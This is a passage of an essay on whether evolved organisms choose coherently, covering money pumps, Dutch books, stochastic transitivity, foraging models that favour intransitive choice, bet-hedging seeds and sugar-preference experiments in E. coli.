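# Are evolved organisms coherent? Inconsistent choice from bacteria to humans

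## Coherence, money pumps and Dutch books

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if one preference ordering and one set of probabilities can describe all its choices and beliefs. Someone who knows an incoherent agent's preferences can, at least in principle, offer it a series of trades or bets that it finds acceptable one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. Philosophers and economists developed this idea with people in mind, and biologists have since applied it to birds, insects, worms and microbes.

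Living things generally achieve their ends well. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, describes hummingbirds choosing among flowers that differ in depth and in the sweetness and volume of their nectar, and rock ant colonies choosing among nests that differ in darkness and entrance size. Animals that made such choices badly left fewer descendants. Yet experimenters have found that many species, including humans, choose inconsistently, for instance by reversing their preference between two foods when a third, worse food is added. How coherent are evolved organisms, and would greater intelligence make them more so?

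### What consistent preference requires

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preference as "a comparative attitude". Biologists can't ask animals about their attitudes, so they judge preference by behaviour and say that an animal prefers A to B if it takes A more often when both are available.

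Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as equally good. There is disagreement about whether a rational agent must have complete preferences. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Bateson's example, someone who prefers a cherry to a pear and a pear to an apple should prefer the cherry to the apple. If that person picks the apple over the cherry, the three preferences form a cycle.

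Two further conditions concern how choices change when an option is added. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ratio of choices between the existing options stay the same. Regularity, a weaker condition, requires that a new option never raise the share of an old one. Suppose a bird makes 60 of its 100 visits to flower A and 40 to flower B. An experimenter then adds flower C, which is poorer than both and draws 10 of every 100 visits. If A now gets 54 visits and B gets 36, the ratio is still three to two, and the bird satisfies both conditions. If A keeps its 60 and B drops to 30, the ratio becomes two to one, which violates independence but not regularity. Biologists also call this a violation of the constant ratio rule. If A rises to 65, the bird violates both conditions. An added option that shifts choice in this way, usually an inferior one, is called a decoy.

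Expected utility theory extends consistency to choices with uncertain results. The agent attaches a number, a utility, to every outcome, and ranks each act X by the average of those numbers, weighting each outcome o by its probability under X:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

The usual example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Suppose walking dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, walking dry with one 8, and getting soaked 0. If the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and carrying it has 8, so carrying it is the better choice. Leaving it at home is better if the chance of rain is below 0.2.

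An agent can count as an expected utility maximizer without doing any such sums. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out the standard result for gambles with finitely many outcomes. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two conditions on gambles, then there is a utility function whose expected values rank the gambles exactly as the agent does. One condition is also called independence. It requires, for example, that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefer a gamble with a 30% chance of X to the same gamble with Y in its place. The other, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Utility in this sense summarizes an agent's choices, so one can claim that even the bacterium *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximizer.

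### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with A and ten coins. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a coin, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B for C and a coin, and after that A for B and a coin. The agent accepts both. It now holds A again but has only seven coins. Two more rounds leave it with A and one coin, and a final swap leaves it with C and no coins.

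An intelligent person can have cyclic preferences of this sort. In the earliest version, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955, a job candidate has three offers: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He cares less about a $500 difference in pay than about a step in rank, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But he cares more about a $1,000 difference than about rank, so he prefers assistant to full. In Gustafsson's retelling, the dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has paid $60 and is back to the contract he began with.

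A simple rule of thumb has the same effect, even though each comparison is sensible on its own. Suppose ants compare nests on darkness, entrance size and floor area, and prefer whichever nest is better on at least two of the three. If the nests rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on darkness, B, C, A on entrance size and C, A, B on floor area, then the ants prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The pump shows that a cycle of preferences is enough to make a sure loss possible. It doesn't show how often such losses happen, because the argument assumes a trader who knows the preferences and wants to profit from them, offers that keep coming, preferences that stay the same in the meantime, and an agent who takes each offer as if it were the last. Without that last assumption, the simple pump stops working. If the agent knows that exactly three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the game, it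 can work backwards. Once it holds B, it will pay to get A back, so accepting B at the second offer means ending with A and three coins fewer. It would rather have C and one coin fewer, so it will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, it accepts the first offer, pays one coin for C, which it prefers to A, and stops.

Gustafsson shows that an agent can still end up paying for what it could have kept if it plans without predicting its own later choices. Such an agent may survey all the plans open to it and settle on ending up with B, without considering that once it holds B it will want to swap again. He also constructs more complex pumps that work against agents who do look ahead, and he argues against the reply that an agent can protect itself by resolutely sticking to a plan.

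Gustafsson also insists that the victim must know the whole set-up in advance, since losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. Laboratory animals hardly ever meet that standard. This matters for showing that they are irrational, but much less for finding out whether their preferences form a cycle. A short-sighted agent with a fixed, transitive ranking trades only for options it ranks higher, even if it doesn't know what comes next, so its trades can never lead back to where it began.

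### The Dutch book

The corresponding argument for beliefs concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. A ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains is worth 0.60 to this person, and so is a ticket that pays 1.00 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for 0.60 each.

| | Rain | No rain |
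|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Rain ticket pays | 1.00 | 0 |
| No-rain ticket pays | 0 | 1.00 |
| Result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The philosopher Alan Hajek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets, bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. For example, someone with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would sell two tickets, one paying 1.00 if it rains and the other paying 1.00 if it doesn't, for a total of 0.80, and then have to pay out 1.00. More generally, as Mahtani explains in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, a bookmaker can construct such a set whenever an agent's credences in a claim and in its negation don't add up to 1. Agents who break the other rules of probability are also open to Dutch books.

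It matters that the loss is guaranteed. A person who pays 0.50 for a ticket on a fair coin and loses has had bad luck, and nothing was wrong with their credences. In the rain case, Mahtani imagines the bookmaker with a spreadsheet of the agent's credences and no other information about the world. He can still work out which bets the agent will accept and that the agent must lose money on them.

A Dutch book can be completed in one sitting, whereas a money pump needs a sequence of trades. Otherwise the assumptions are similar. A Dutch book requires a willing bookmaker and a bettor who treats credences as prices at which to buy or sell, and who judges each ticket separately without adding up the pair. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers still disagree about what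 he meant to show and whether a sound version exists.

A sure loss does not always indicate incoherence. Mahtani describes Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but who is only 80% sure that this is her credence. She will therefore sell, for 0.80, a ticket that pays 1.00 if her credence is 0.75. She is bound to lose 0.20, yet her only fault is imperfect knowledge of her own mind, which it would be strange to call incoherence. Mahtani proposes treating a set of bets as evidence of incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, with the logical words held fixed. This test excludes Charlotte's bet but still counts the two rain tickets, which lose whatever "rain" means. The distinction is useful for biology because it seems unreasonable to expect any organism to know its own credences perfectly.

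### Choice by frequencies

Organisms don't always make the same choice when offered the same options. A bird that meets the same two feeders a hundred times may take the richer one 70 times and the poorer one 30, so a single visit to the poorer feeder reveals very little about which feeder the bird prefers. Researchers therefore restate transitivity in terms of proportions. Write P(A over B) for the proportion of trials in which an animal takes A when A and B are the only options, and suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires P(A over C) to be at least one half too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two proportions.

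Suppose an animal chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If it chooses A over C 75% of the time, it satisfies the strong condition. At 65% it fails the strong condition but meets an intermediate one. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of odour choice in a nematode worm, defines this intermediate condition by the smaller of the two proportions, here 60%. At 55% the animal meets only the weak condition. At 45% it fails that too, and its majority choices form a cycle. Violating only the strong condition is therefore fairly mild evidence of incoherence, since the ranking A, B, C still fits every majority choice.

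Measured proportions are also only estimates. An animal that chooses A over C 60% of the time will, by chance, choose A fewer than ten times in about one in eight sessions of twenty trials. To account for this, the worm researchers simulated 10,000 sets of results for each trio of odours, consistent with their measurement error, and counted how often each grade of transitivity occurred.

There is a deeper difficulty, which no number of trials removes. The chooser's ranking may itself change from moment to moment. Suppose that at any moment an animal holds one of three orders, each for a third of the time:

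| Order at the moment | Takes, from A and B | Takes, from B and C | Takes, from A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority choice | A, two to one | B, two to one | C, two to one |

The ants' nests ranked in these same three orders on their three criteria. Over many trials the animal chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. Because its choices come from a mixture of orders, the pooled data form a cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though the animal's preferences were not cyclic at any moment. Gustafsson gives the version with people, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785. If each third of an electorate holds a different one of the three orders, majority rule yields the same cycle.

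Hunger can change an animal's preference order. Choice that varies with the chooser's condition is called state-dependent, and pooling hungry and sated trials can create a cycle from two or more rankings that are each consistent. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* likewise lists mixed motivations within a single test as one source of intransitive results.

A different condition can separate a mixture of orders from at least some truly cyclic choosers. It is the triangle inequality:

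P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The inequality can be derived by giving each transitive order one point if A ranks above B and another if B ranks above C, then subtracting one if A ranks above C. An order that gets both points must rank A above C, so it loses one and scores 1. Every other order gets at most one point, so no order, and therefore no average of orders, can score above 1. The mixture in the table scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so it just satisfies the inequality. An animal that always chose in a cycle would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which violates it.

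Michel Regenwetter and colleagues proposed this mixture model as a test of transitivity in people. For up to five options, choices are consistent with the model if and only if the inequality holds for every trio in every arrangement, as stated in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, which applied the test to people with frontal brain damage. A cycle with the same majority on all three pairs can therefore come from a mixture of orders only if that majority is no larger than two to one. At 80% on each pair, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, above the limit of 1, so changing rankings cannot explain the result.

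*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. The animal in the table passes the triangle inequality but fails weak stochastic transitivity. An animal with proportions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 does the opposite, failing the inequality with a sum of 1.2. An experimenter's verdict on a species can therefore depend on which condition they test.

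Being transitive at every moment doesn't make a chooser safe either. Suppose the trader from the money pump meets the animal in the table and offers to replace its A with C, then C with B, then B with A, at a price of one coin per swap, repeating any offer the animal turns down. If the animal's order changes independently between offers, and it always cares enough to pay, it accepts two offers in three. It therefore loses coins a little more slowly than an agent with a true cycle. Whether this is exploitation is less clear, because each payment bought what the animal wanted at the time. A person who pays for a meal when hungry and for a bed when tired also ends the day with less money.

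### Fixing the outcomes

All these tests assume that A on one occasion is the same option as A on another. Without that assumption, any behaviour counts as coherent, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For any agent, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 if it would not. The agent scores 1 at every step and any other behaviour scores less, so the agent maximizes U perfectly. For the victim of the money pump, this function gives the highest score to the history in which it hands over three coins and gets A back. Grace (2021), who discusses Shah's argument, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which also counts as maximizing some utility function.

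Economists had already reached a similar result. Zambrano (2005) proved that if an analyst sees only an agent's actions and knows nothing about its payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions is consistent with maximizing some utility over time.

The tests still have content, but it depends on assumptions about what the creature wants and which outcomes count as different. The victim of the money pump is worse off only if it wants coins, or what coins buy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states that arguments from sure loss apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. In an experiment, the animal can fail only once the researcher has decided which outcomes count and which differences between them matter. For example, the researcher might treat two drops of sugar water of equal size and strength as the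 same option on Monday and on Tuesday.

An organism can also wrongly fail a test of coherence because it responds to a difference that the researcher ignored. Researchers can make that defence fairly by measuring the difference independently, for example by weighing the animals or recording when they last fed. Redescribing the options after the fact would excuse any inconsistency. For the same reason, it makes sense to call an organism approximately coherent only over a stated set of options, meaning that it rarely violates the conditions over that set or loses little when it does.

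### Three meanings of rationality

Biologists, economists and philosophers have often misunderstood one another here because they use "rational" for different things. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006). Philosophers and psychologists generally call a belief or action rational if the agent reached it by sound reasoning. Economists mean consistent choice, whatever process produces it. Biologists mean behaviour that maximizes fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of relatives.

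Transitivity, regularity and the other axioms test whether choices are consistent. A slime mould could satisfy them all without reasoning, and careful reasoning doesn't guarantee that a person will. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, endorse the conclusion of Kacelnik and his colleagues Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. They are not sufficient because an animal that always prefers the less nourishing of two foods has transitive preferences but starves. The more surprising claim, that they are not necessary, depends on how animals make their choices.

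Bateson still gives a reason to expect some connection. A foraging bird can't tell how visiting one flower will affect how many descendants it has, so it must choose by something it can detect within a single bout of feeding, such as energy gained per minute. The better measure might be the chance of surviving until morning for a small bird on a winter night, or energy gained per unit used for a worker bee deciding how much nectar to carry. If the animal gives every option an absolute value on such a scale and takes the highest, its choices will be transitive and regular. A violation is therefore evidence that it is choosing by some other method, or that its scale shifted between trials. Any resulting loss of food or offspring has to be measured separately.

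## Whether natural selection should produce coherent choosers

Organisms that waste food, time or mating opportunities leave fewer offspring, and small differences compound. If one lineage of finches raises 1% fewer young per generation than its rival because it forages badly, its numbers relative to the rival's fall to 37% of their starting level after 100 generations and to less than one in 20,000 after 1,000. Every living organism descends from a long line of ancestors that survived such competition, so it seems reasonable to expect organisms to act roughly as if they were maximizing their expected fitness. An organism that ranked all its options by expected fitness would also choose consistently.

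### Bacteria as utility maximizers

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and AI alignment, applies this argument to *E. coli* in *Embedded Agency*. He imagines biologists have a complete physical model of the bacterium, down to the speed of every reaction. He thinks there are strong reasons to expect its information processing to approximate Bayesian reasoning, revising probabilities on new evidence by the rules of conditional probability. He also expects its decisions to approximately maximize the expected value of some utility function, and that function to approximate fitness in the environment where its ancestors evolved. He asks how to work back from the physical model to those beliefs and utilities.

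Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that "approximates" is so loose here that it is deeply misleading. He compared the bacterium to the "blue-minimising robot" from a well-known thought experiment, which fires a laser at anything blue it sees. The robot reduces the amount of blue in front of it but wouldn't look for blue things elsewhere, so someone who took it for a maximizer would predict its behaviour badly in any new situation. Ngo also said that nobody should describe a single neuron as even approximately a Bayesian reasoner.

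Wentworth replied that people run into trouble because they start from the wrong theorem. The standard result on expected utility takes gambles with stated probabilities as given and doesn't explain what a probability inside a bacterium would be. Dutch book arguments and a related theorem about asset prices instead assume that nobody can exploit the agent, and show that it therefore maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities. Ngo had also argued elsewhere that we can't recover an agent's utilities from its behaviour alone, since we never see what it would have done in other circumstances. Wentworth answered that we can look inside the agent, since a biologist with a full physical model could check whether an agent that travels in circles is computing anything about travelling in circles.

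This is a good answer to the worry that any behaviour maximizes something, because the mechanism is evidence independent of the behaviour. It gives much less support to the word "approximates", because the theorems describe agents that are never open to a sure loss and don't measure how close to a maximizer an agent is if it is occasionally open to one. Like any claim of approximate coherence, the one about *E. coli* needs a stated set of options and a measure of failure, such as how much growth a bacterium loses when its preferences among sugars don't match how well it grows on them.

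The philosopher Samir Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, gives a more exact argument for part of Wentworth's claim. An animal is foraging where there may be a snake, a leopard or no predator at all. The best response to a snake is to climb a tree, and the best response to a leopard is to run. The payoffs are numbers of offspring:

| | No predator | Snake | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
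| Probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without further information, staying put is best, with an expected payoff of 5. Suppose the animal now receives a signal that reliably indicates whether a predator is present but not which kind. After an alarm, the probability of a snake is 2/3 and that of a leopard 1/3, so climbing has an expected payoff of 2.67, fleeing 1.33 and staying put 0. An animal that climbs after an alarm and otherwise stays put averages 6.33 offspring. One that ignores the signal averages 5, and a very cautious one that flees at every alarm, to be sure of at least 1 offspring, averages 5.67.

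The result generalizes. Write x(E) for the action that policy x prescribes after signal E, and V for the offspring this action yields in state θ. The policy's expected number of offspring is then

Σ p(E) · Σ p(θ given E) · V(x(E), θ)

where the first sum runs over signals and the second over states. Each signal's term depends only on the action taken after that signal, so the best policy takes, after each signal, the action with the highest expected payoff given that signal. A Bayesian with accurate beliefs, and a utility function that matches its fitness, would do exactly this.

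However, an animal with the simple reflex "climb at an alarm, otherwise stay" would do the same. Okasha says such an animal is Bayesian only in an "as if" sense. His proof identifies the best policy but doesn't show that evolution will reach it. Evolution sometimes can't, for instance when the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene, since their offspring won't all inherit both.

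### An optimal cycle

Selection would at least push towards coherence if the fittest policy were always consistent, but several biologists have built models in which the fittest policy is inconsistent, at least on the usual tests. The clearest is in McNamara, Trimmer and Houston's *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014). The animal in their model maximizes its long-run rate of energy gain. According to the University of Bristol's announcement of the study, the model assumes that the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle. Their numerical example has three foods, and eating a food doesn't use it up.

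| | Food A | Food B | Food C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Handling time | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of disappearing, per unit of time | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Chance of reappearing, per unit of time | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the animal finds both A and B, it should take B. B will probably stay available for a long time, so the animal can eat four helpings of B in the time that A takes, gaining 32 units of energy instead of 20.

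When it finds B and C, it should take C. C yields 18 units in the time it would take to get 16 from two helpings of B, and B will almost certainly still be there afterwards.

When the animal finds A and C, it should take A. Both foods will probably vanish within a few units of time, so the animal will get only one of them. A yields 20 units of energy and C yields 18. C takes half as long, which leaves ten more units of time in which other food might turn up, but that chance is so small that it adds less than one unit of energy on average.

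So the best policy takes B over A, C over B, and A over C. When all three foods are present, however, the animal should take C, because it can go back to B afterwards. Adding B to a choice between A and C therefore moves C from never chosen to always chosen, which violates both independence and regularity.

The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) quotes, saw nothing anomalous in this animal's choices, because there are really more than three options. C is two different options, depending on whether B is also available. If we describe each option by how much the animal can expect to eat over the next 20 units of time, one ranking covers every choice it makes: C followed by two helpings of B is worth about 34, four helpings of B about 32, A on its own 20, and C on its own a little under 19.

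Redescribing the options can make any choice look consistent, but this redescription is more defensible than most because the modellers fixed the quantity to be maximized in advance and because it makes a prediction that could fail. If none of the three foods ever disappeared, the best policy would rank them by energy per unit of time (1.8 for C, 1.6 for B and 1.0 for A), and the cycle would vanish. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist, told Nature News that experimenters might test such ideas by training animals on foods that disappear and reappear at different rates.

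Biologists who work with optimality models generally welcome revising them when observed choices deviate from their predictions. *Irrational choice and the value of information* treats such deviations as a way to improve the models. Even so, a revised model should be judged by how well it predicts the results of new experiments, not by its fit to the old anomaly.

The animal's inconsistency can also become harmful if the animal doesn't track how long foods last and simply inherits a habit of taking A over C. In a laboratory where both foods are always available, this habit gives it 1.0 units of energy per unit of time instead of the 1.8 it could get, a loss of 44%. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out more generally, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, that several rules may perform equally well where they evolved, but some may perform very badly in a new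 environment.

### Options as insurance

The models before 2014 relied on changes in the animal's own condition. In the model in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007), an option the animal isn't currently choosing can still matter because it insures against a run of bad luck. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes the set-up. The animal has to survive the winter and can forage in three ways, which offer equally nutritious food but differ in the risk of predators and the chance of finding food. The policy that gives it the best chance of survival includes intransitive choices when its energy reserves are intermediate.

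A simplified case shows how the insurance works. A bird has two days to get through before spring, and enough fat to survive one day without food but not two. It can forage in a thicket, where there are no hawks but it finds food only 40% of the time. In a hedge, a hawk kills it 10% of the time, and if it survives it finds food 80% of the time. In an open field, a hawk kills it 20% of the time, and if it survives it always finds food. If the bird eats on the first day, it can spend the second safely in the thicket, but otherwise it must find food on the second day or starve.

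| Place on the first day | Survival, thicket and hedge only | Survival, with the field added |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 83.2% | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 88.0% |
| Hedge | 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.72) = 85.0% | 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 86.4% |
| Field | – | 80.0% |

Without the field, a bird that is hungry on the second day does best in the hedge, where its chance of survival is 72%, so it's worth accepting some danger on the first day to avoid being hungry on the second. With the field, the hungry bird's chance rises to 80%, and the bird does better to start in the thicket. Adding the field violates regularity because it moves the bird's first choice from the hedge to the thicket, even though the bird doesn't go to the field that day.

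Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, reached the same conclusion with models of state-dependent behaviour. In these models, as *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes them, a predator chooses which herd to attack, and the best choice can depend even on a herd it never attacks.

Cycles can arise in such models because each option in a pair is the fallback for the other, so an option's value depends on what it is paired with. Value also depends on the animal's condition, as experimenters have found by varying hunger in starlings. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* treats an option's value as the joint product of its properties and the chooser's state. This dependence on state causes no problem inside a model, but it makes real animals hard to test.

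Veit, following Okasha, concludes that we should evaluate the strategy rather than the single choice. He goes further and denies that there is one true theory of rationality that could tell us whether rational preferences must be transitive. He treats transitivity as an idealization that is useful in some models and misleading in others. This seems right about the word "rational", but whether an organism is coherent over a particular set of options still has a definite answer. The bird in the example is coherent over plans for reaching spring but incoherent over places to forage.

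### Bet-hedging

Okasha's argument for Bayesian updating assumes that selection favours whichever policy has the highest expected number of offspring. He points out that this holds in a large population whose members face separate risks. Meeting a snake may be a separate risk for each animal, but a drought affects them all at once, so the assumption may not hold.

Consider a desert plant that lives for one season, in a place where half the years are wet and half are dry. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a dormant seed survives to the next year. The best genotype depends on how we average:

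| Share germinating each year | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Long-run factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The genotype whose seeds all germinate does best on average but dies out in the first dry year. If half germinate, 1,000 seeds become 2,500 after a wet year and then 1,250 after a dry one, so the population grows by a factor of √(2.5 × 0.5), or about 1.12, per year. The best germination rate here is one third, which does slightly better. Biologists call this strategy of leaving some seeds dormant bet-hedging.

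The genotype follows a consistent policy of germinating with a probability of one third, which maximizes the expected logarithm of its yearly growth. Its individual seeds still look erratic, because one can germinate while a genetically identical seed in the same soil doesn't. The dormant seed also seems to have made a mistake, since staying dormant leaves one seed and germinating would have yielded two on average.

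The seeds' behavior can be reconciled with expected utility. Okasha reports a result, reached independently by Arthur Robson and John McNamara, that under shared risk the best policy maximizes expected offspring relative to distorted probabilities, which give more weight to the times when the whole population does badly. Here, the distorted probability of each kind of year is its true probability divided by the population's growth in it. This gives 0.5/2 = 1/4 for wet years and 0.5/0.67 = 3/4 for dry ones. With these probabilities, a germinating seed has an expected 4 × 1/4 = 1 descendant, the same as a dormant one. The two options are equally good, so choosing between them at random violates no axiom.

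The plants therefore behave as if three years in four were dry, when only half are. The implied probabilities add up to 1, so no bookmaker could construct a Dutch book from them, but anyone who used them to bet on the weather would lose money on average.

Alan Grafen and Philip Curry restore the ordinary theory differently, by counting an organism's expected share of the whole population's reproduction. Okasha doubts that animals could choose this way, because they would need to know how everyone else is doing and which risks are shared. A seed doesn't need this information, because selection can set its germination rate. But that works only while the pattern of wet and dry years stays much the same, and an animal facing many kinds of risk can't inherit a separate rate for each.

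### Why selection may stop short

The apparent inconsistencies described so far came from policies that were the best available, but selection may also leave organisms with inconsistencies that don't benefit them. Selection acts against an inconsistency only if it reduces the number of offspring an organism leaves. A bird that prefers berry A to B, B to C, and C to A may never meet a sequence of offers that exploits this cycle, because nothing in its environment offers to swap one berry for another. Even a harmful inconsistency can persist if the harm is small enough. In a population of 10,000 breeding animals, chance outweighs selection when differences in fitness are much smaller than about 1 in 10,000.

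Coherence also has disadvantages. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues that preferences evolve because they help an animal select actions efficiently. By preferences he means internal states that represent how valuable different outcomes or actions are. Foraging, drinking, resting and mating have different benefits and use up different resources, and an animal that can compare them will allocate its efforts better. According to Spurrett, no organism completely and consistently represents the value of everything it can do, although this argument alone suggests that organisms should.

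One reason is that producing and processing such representations takes resources. Another is that the information is often poor. For instance, artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar, and the signal from salt receptors varies with how much sodium is already in the body. Spurrett suggests that an animal might have detailed preferences among foods but switch between foraging and other activities by a mechanism that doesn't involve preferences. Such an animal would probably be fairly consistent within one kind of choice and less consistent across kinds.

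Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything other than offspring, given that offspring are what count in evolution. They argue that selection can easily adjust the strength of an urge but has great difficulty building in knowledge of how the world works. For example, mutations can readily make sexual desire stronger or weaker, but they can't easily produce someone who knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time.

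In their model, a creature decides whether to take an option such as eating. Its chance of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It sees only noisy signals of p and q, and it has to turn both into estimates by the same rule. If success has a utility of 1 and the act of eating has a utility of y, then the creature eats when

y + estimate of p > estimate of q

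The creature maximizes its fitness by eating whenever p is greater than q. If its estimates were perfect, the best value of y would be zero, and it would care only about success. If it consistently underrates the benefit of eating by 0.1, a liking for food of y = 0.1 corrects the error.

Inconsistency arises because the size of the error varies between situations. Suppose hunting conditions changed often enough in the past that people could learn about them, while the risk of famine stayed much the same however plentiful food had recently been. Someone's judgement that a hunt is too dangerous would then be fairly reliable, but not their judgement that they can safely leave a steak uneaten.

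A utility for steak that depends on which options are in view can suit both decisions, while a single fixed utility can't. Suppose eating a steak adds 2 units of utility and leaving one uneaten subtracts 3. At the table, eating is better than refusing by 5, so a person needs very strong reasons to refuse. At home, steak adds only 2 to the value of hunting, so moderately bad news is enough to cancel the trip. The same person might pay to avoid a restaurant that serves steak, even knowing that they would order salad there, because leaving the steak uneaten would subtract 3.

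Describing the options more finely can make the choices of McNamara's forager consistent, but not this person's, at least if what matters is reproduction, because a salad is equally nourishing whether or not there is a steak nearby. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that the resulting inner conflict is useful rather than an evolutionary error, but they also show that someone who fully understood the world would do strictly better by caring only about descendants. Letting irrelevant options affect choice is the best way to compensate for a mind's limited understanding, so better-informed minds might need to do it less.

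Noise inside the brain can have a similar effect. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied a way of comparing options piece by piece that gives less weight to whichever option is currently behind. This method can produce cycles, but it makes choices more accurate when noise enters late in the process.

Evolutionary arguments for rationality therefore tend to confuse two standards. *Evolution, Rationality, and Coherence Criteria* (Polonioli, 2014) separates them using the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's terms, coherence (judgements fit together) and correspondence (judgements fit the world). Psychologists have found many violations of coherence in human reasoning, which seems to conflict with the argument that evolution must have made us good reasoners. Polonioli points out that the findings and the argument can both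 be correct if the argument is about correspondence. The desert seeds are the opposite case, since their implied beliefs about rain are coherent but false. An organism's success in its natural environment is thus weak evidence that its choices are coherent, and the direct way to find out is to offer it the choices.

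## Choice experiments on bacteria, slime moulds and worms

Bacteria and slime moulds have no neurons, and the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302, so researchers define choice by what an organism does. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review of slime mould behaviour, defines a decision as the selection of one option from a set, based on features the organism can perceive, whatever the mechanism. *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms*, a 2025 review, describes decision-like behaviour even in pea plants and single-celled paramecia. A behavioural definition is enough for consistency tests, because they only measure which option an organism takes.

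### Bacteria

When *E. coli* has both glucose and lactose, it uses up the glucose first. Growth then pauses briefly before the cells start on the lactose. Cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, switches on the genes for using most other sugars by binding to a protein called CRP. Taking up glucose lowers cyclic AMP, so those genes stay mostly off.

Aidelberg, Towbin and colleagues (2014), in *Hierarchy of non-glucose sugars in Escherichia coli*, looked for a hierarchy among six sugars other than glucose. They used strains of the bacterium that glow green when the genes for a particular sugar are active, and grew them in all 15 pairs of sugars. In each pair, the genes for one sugar stayed close to full activity, while those for the other fell to between a tenth and a half of their usual level.

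All 15 results fit one ranking: lactose, arabinose, xylose, sorbitol, rhamnose, ribose. The bacteria's growth rates on each sugar alone follow the same order, from a doubling about every 80 minutes on lactose to one about every 145 minutes on ribose. The results are unlikely to fit a single ranking by luck, because if a coin toss had settled each pair, the chance of getting any transitive ranking of the six sugars would have been 720 in 32,768, or about 2%.

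The mechanism explains why the bacterium is so consistent. The faster the cells grow, the less active CRP they contain, and each set of genes needs a different amount of it. The ribose genes need about three times as much as the lactose genes to reach full activity, so they are the first to lose activity when a better sugar is present. The same signal therefore determines the choice between every pair of sugars, and it's hard to see how it could produce a cycle of preferences. When Aidelberg and colleagues altered four letters of DNA where CRP binds to the rhamnose genes, rhamnose moved up to about the level of xylose, but the sugars could still be ranked.

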